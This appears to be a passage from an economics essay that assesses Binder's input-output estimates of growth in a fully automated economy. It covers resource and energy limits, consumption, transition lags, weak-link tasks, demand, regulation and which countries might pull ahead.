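Metal shortages would matter little. The best copper ores have already been mined, so copper mines supplying an economy five times as large would need about twice as much capital per tonne. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the combined effect of poorer metal ores at about 0.02 a year.

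Oil is a bigger problem because the world has already extracted about half of what it can recover, and building a capital stock twice as large could use up most of the rest. The economy would then have to run on other energy sources. At the costs expected for 2030 and with no construction lags, growth would be 0.50 a year on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of batteries, compared with 0.79 on today's fuels. Binder accepts that four hours of batteries would not provide a reliable supply.

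The headline range of 0.59 to 0.95 therefore seems too high for an economy that has doubled more than once or twice. The range allows for a doubling of the capital needed for mining and fuel, which gives 0.70 before lags, but not for a complete switch to nuclear or solar power. A doubling time nearer two years than one would fit the energy figures better, and Binder himself suggests this for an economy that gives up fossil fuels at today's costs. Forethought replies that resource shortages have never capped growth in the past, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. But those economies took decades to double, so their record is only limited reassurance about one that doubles every year or two.

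People would also want to consume some of the output. A standard model of saving gives

actual growth = (g − ρ) / η.

The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value something for each year they have to wait, partly because a disaster might stop them from enjoying it. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results fit a ρ of about 0.10 and an η of about 1.5. With these values, the lower growth rate falls from 0.59 to about 0.32, the doubling time rises to 2.2 years, and just over half of output goes into growth. At present, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out capital.

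### Starting from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, so it would first have to change what it produces.

A simple calculation shows why a slow start need not last. Suppose investors put a share s of today's output into automated plants every year. The plants reinvest everything they make and grow at a rate g, and v is the capital needed for $1 of yearly output. Their output equals the whole of today's economy after

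t = ln(1 + g × v / s) / g years.

With g at 0.6 and v at 3, the result takes 4.5 years if the economy invests 13% of output, about what Americans now put into physical capital, and 12.5 years if it invests 0.1%. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because the automated plants themselves produce most of the capital.

Binder also modelled the change industry by industry, using a simplified version of the tables with 71 industries. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of them. Energy takes longest because it is already a large industry and each new power station requires a lot of capital. With plausible lags and saving rates, energy output takes four to five years to double. If the country reinvests half its output and the average lag is half a year, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years.

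For the first few years, physical goods could become more expensive as investors compete for steel and machinery, and factories might hire more people than they do now. The model probably makes this period look too smooth, because it has a single planner who always knows which industry to expand next and it starts with robots that can already do every job. By contrast, Chinese solar companies each made their own decisions and together built twice as many factories as the world needed.

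### Why older methods allow faster growth

These figures are based on the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive. With cheap robot labour, they might choose differently. When Binder allows for this, his central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from removing what only people need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. This alone raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year in a version of the model with more detailed construction lags. Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. Building machines to last 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, a machine's twentieth year adds little value because newer machines outnumber it a million to one by then.

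More surprisingly, a fully automated economy could grow faster with old factories than with modern ones. The maximum growth rate implied by American input-output tables has fallen by more than half since 1947. Over those seventy years, firms saved labour by buying more machinery, so each dollar of output came to need more capital. This made sense while wages were high, but robots can supply a worker's labour for about 8% of today's wage, and the maximum growth rate is lower when the production loop needs more capital.

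In the two-industry example, each $1 of machines needed $1 of machine capital, $0.60 of capital for energy and $0.10 of robots. If an older method uses three times as many workers but only $0.70 of machines in the factory, the robots cost $0.30 and total capital falls from $1.70 to $1.60. Growth rises from 0.59 to 0.625, even though the older factory would lose money if it had to pay three times as many people.

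Binder tested this by letting the model choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He found 97 products, such as electricity and aluminium, that were comparable across at least some of those years. Using only the most reliably comparable products and excluding what people need, he got a rate of 1.12 a year. The highest estimates, around 1.8, also rely on shorter-lived equipment, and an AI model guessed how far each kind of capital could shrink as a result, without measurements. The evidence therefore supports a rate slightly above 1 much better than a rate near 2.

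He expects much less from better management than Forethought does. The best tenth of American plants produce roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he attributes only about a third of such gaps to management, research and other things that AI could improve. That implies a gain of little more than 10%, whereas Forethought assumed a tripling. Some of the difference may come from different measures of productivity.

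### Chips and tasks that machines cannot do

One reader objected that the most advanced chips would hold back the whole economy because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder (djbinder on the forum) replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the chip industry could make up for long delays by expanding more. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that his broad industry categories could hide a shortage.

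That last possibility is serious, because an input that makes up a small share of cost can still hold up production. In 2026, FANUC had room to build more robots but had to wait for semiconductors. A model that groups chips with other electronics can also expand output by building more of the easy products rather than more chips. The objection is strongest in the first few years. Later, an economy with plenty of robots and capital could build chip plants too, and the growth rate would depend on how long they take to build.

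Economists more often worry about tasks that machines cannot do at all. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which each one is essential. They call the slowest tasks *weak links*. They set the elasticity of substitution σ, here between one task and another, at 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

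(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to mental work, which they estimate is a third of the economy. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by only 50%. Automating 95% of tasks would raise output twentyfold, or by a factor of 2.7 if σ were 0.25. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%.

Binder's twentyfold limit assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another and that all the workers move into the last unautomated task. Jones and Tonetti's formula instead leaves the workers where they are and lets the other tasks make up for some of the shortage. Both calculations allow more than four doublings before the last tasks stop growth, and Binder expects AI to learn those tasks in the meantime.

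The dispute is mainly about how soon machines will be able to do nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti estimate past automation and project it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the large gains likewise come only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that are weak links.

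Their historical analysis does support the idea of weak links. They calculate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity since 1950 would have disappeared if no further tasks had moved from people to machines, even with the machines already in use still improving. The main weakness is the data on automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". The projections have also changed a lot between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses the January figures, in which AI raised output by 4% by 2040 and an explosion might come after 2100. Two months later, the fastest scenario had an explosion around 2060.

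Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario.

The two sides hardly disagree about what would follow full automation. Jones and Tonetti also find explosive growth once machines can do every task. Binder's loop requires automating only mining, construction, manufacturing and energy, so people could go on teaching and nursing while physical output doubled. Measured national income might rise much more slowly in that case, because the services people still provided would become expensive and take up most spending.

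### Buyers, rules and probability

An economy may be able to double its output even if nobody wants the extra goods. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that production has to end in something that people buy. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would grow faster than consumption, profits would collapse and the country would fill with idle factories, much like China's empty apartment blocks.

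Binder replies that people are far from having enough. Giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, which would take about seven years at his lower growth rate with consumption, if the economy had already changed its mix of industries. The people who lack these goods would also need money to buy them, and full automation would eliminate the wages most people live on. Governments could tax the owners and give everyone an income, but the calculation does not show that they would.

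After that, growth would depend on states and firms building to stay ahead of each other. An arms race can use almost any amount of steel, so demand need not stop growth, but the later doublings would depend on political choices. In most of the real factory cases, demand limited growth more than the machines' ability to make more machines did. FANUC had idle capacity for years, and toolmakers lost most of their customers when the war ended.

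Governments could also forbid the build-out, but Binder thinks they would find a ban hard to sustain. If one American state banned robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China would gain a much larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed on a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing the technology. The notes to a Forethought podcast with Binder describe restraint as unstable for the same reason.

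This argument is stronger for a large country than for a small one. A small country that allowed robots would still have to buy chips, machine tools and power equipment until its own loop could make them, and the countries that sell them could refuse. The American ban on new Chinese humanoids shows that governments are willing to give up cheap robots for other reasons. Rules that only slow construction would also reduce growth. With a lag of about a month for equipment, lengthening the average wait for buildings from three months to two years cuts the maximum growth rate from 0.70 to 0.48 a year.

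Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, argues more generally that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This is a fair description of the input-output calculation, which gives a growth rate on the assumption that machines can do all the work. Government tables don't include the probability that they can. Binder argues separately that AI able to do all mental work could also control robots, and that the profits would be too large to ignore. But he also writes that current AI is not close to this level, and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

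*The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that anyone who forecasts growth of a few per cent is in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen, because the physical equipment by itself could grow much faster.

### Which states would pull ahead

A country's lead, like a firm's, widens only if the country grows faster than its rivals. In Binder's figures, faster permits or lower consumption could produce that faster growth. If two countries each have a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year, and one reinvests 80% of its output while the other reinvests half, the first grows at 0.47 a year and the second at 0.30. The ratio of the first economy's size to the second's then doubles about every four years.

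A government that can hold down consumption would therefore have an advantage. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial race, and this advantage is one reason to take that suggestion seriously. Soviet planners also held down consumption to raise investment, but they wasted much of the capital, and full automation would not prevent such waste.

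The same podcast notes suggest that a country with twice its rival's output could have the equivalent of 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. An economy growing by 2.3% a year doubles in about 30 years. But past growth brought better technology as well as more goods. A country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories, as in Binder's model, would have twice as many drones as its rival but no better ones, though the larger number could still decide a long war.

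Robots may not stay in the country that makes them. Suppose a robot earns its owner 60% of its price each year in one country and 55% in another, perhaps because the first has cheaper electricity or issues permits sooner. If returns did not fall as more robots arrived, owners who were free to choose would send all new robots to the first country, and a small difference in productivity would put nearly all the growth there. In practice, returns would fall as the best sites and power connections filled up, so some robots would still be used in the second country.

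Owners abroad would still collect the profits, but the host country would get the factories, the tax revenue and, in a war, control of the machines. A country could thus own a large share of the world's robots and have little industry at home. Governments worried about this would probably restrict robot exports or factory ownership, which would slow the growth of everyone's capital.

Inside each country, full automation could weaken ordinary people's influence over their government. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. A state whose income came from automated factories and whose weapons needed few operators would depend on its citizens much less. He compares such a state to countries whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore the public.

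Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, with the revenue under public control. This suggests that the effects of full automation depend heavily on who owns the machines and what rights people have before their work stops being needed. Citizens are better placed to secure a share of the output while they can still bargain with strikes, taxes and votes than after the factories can run without their labor.
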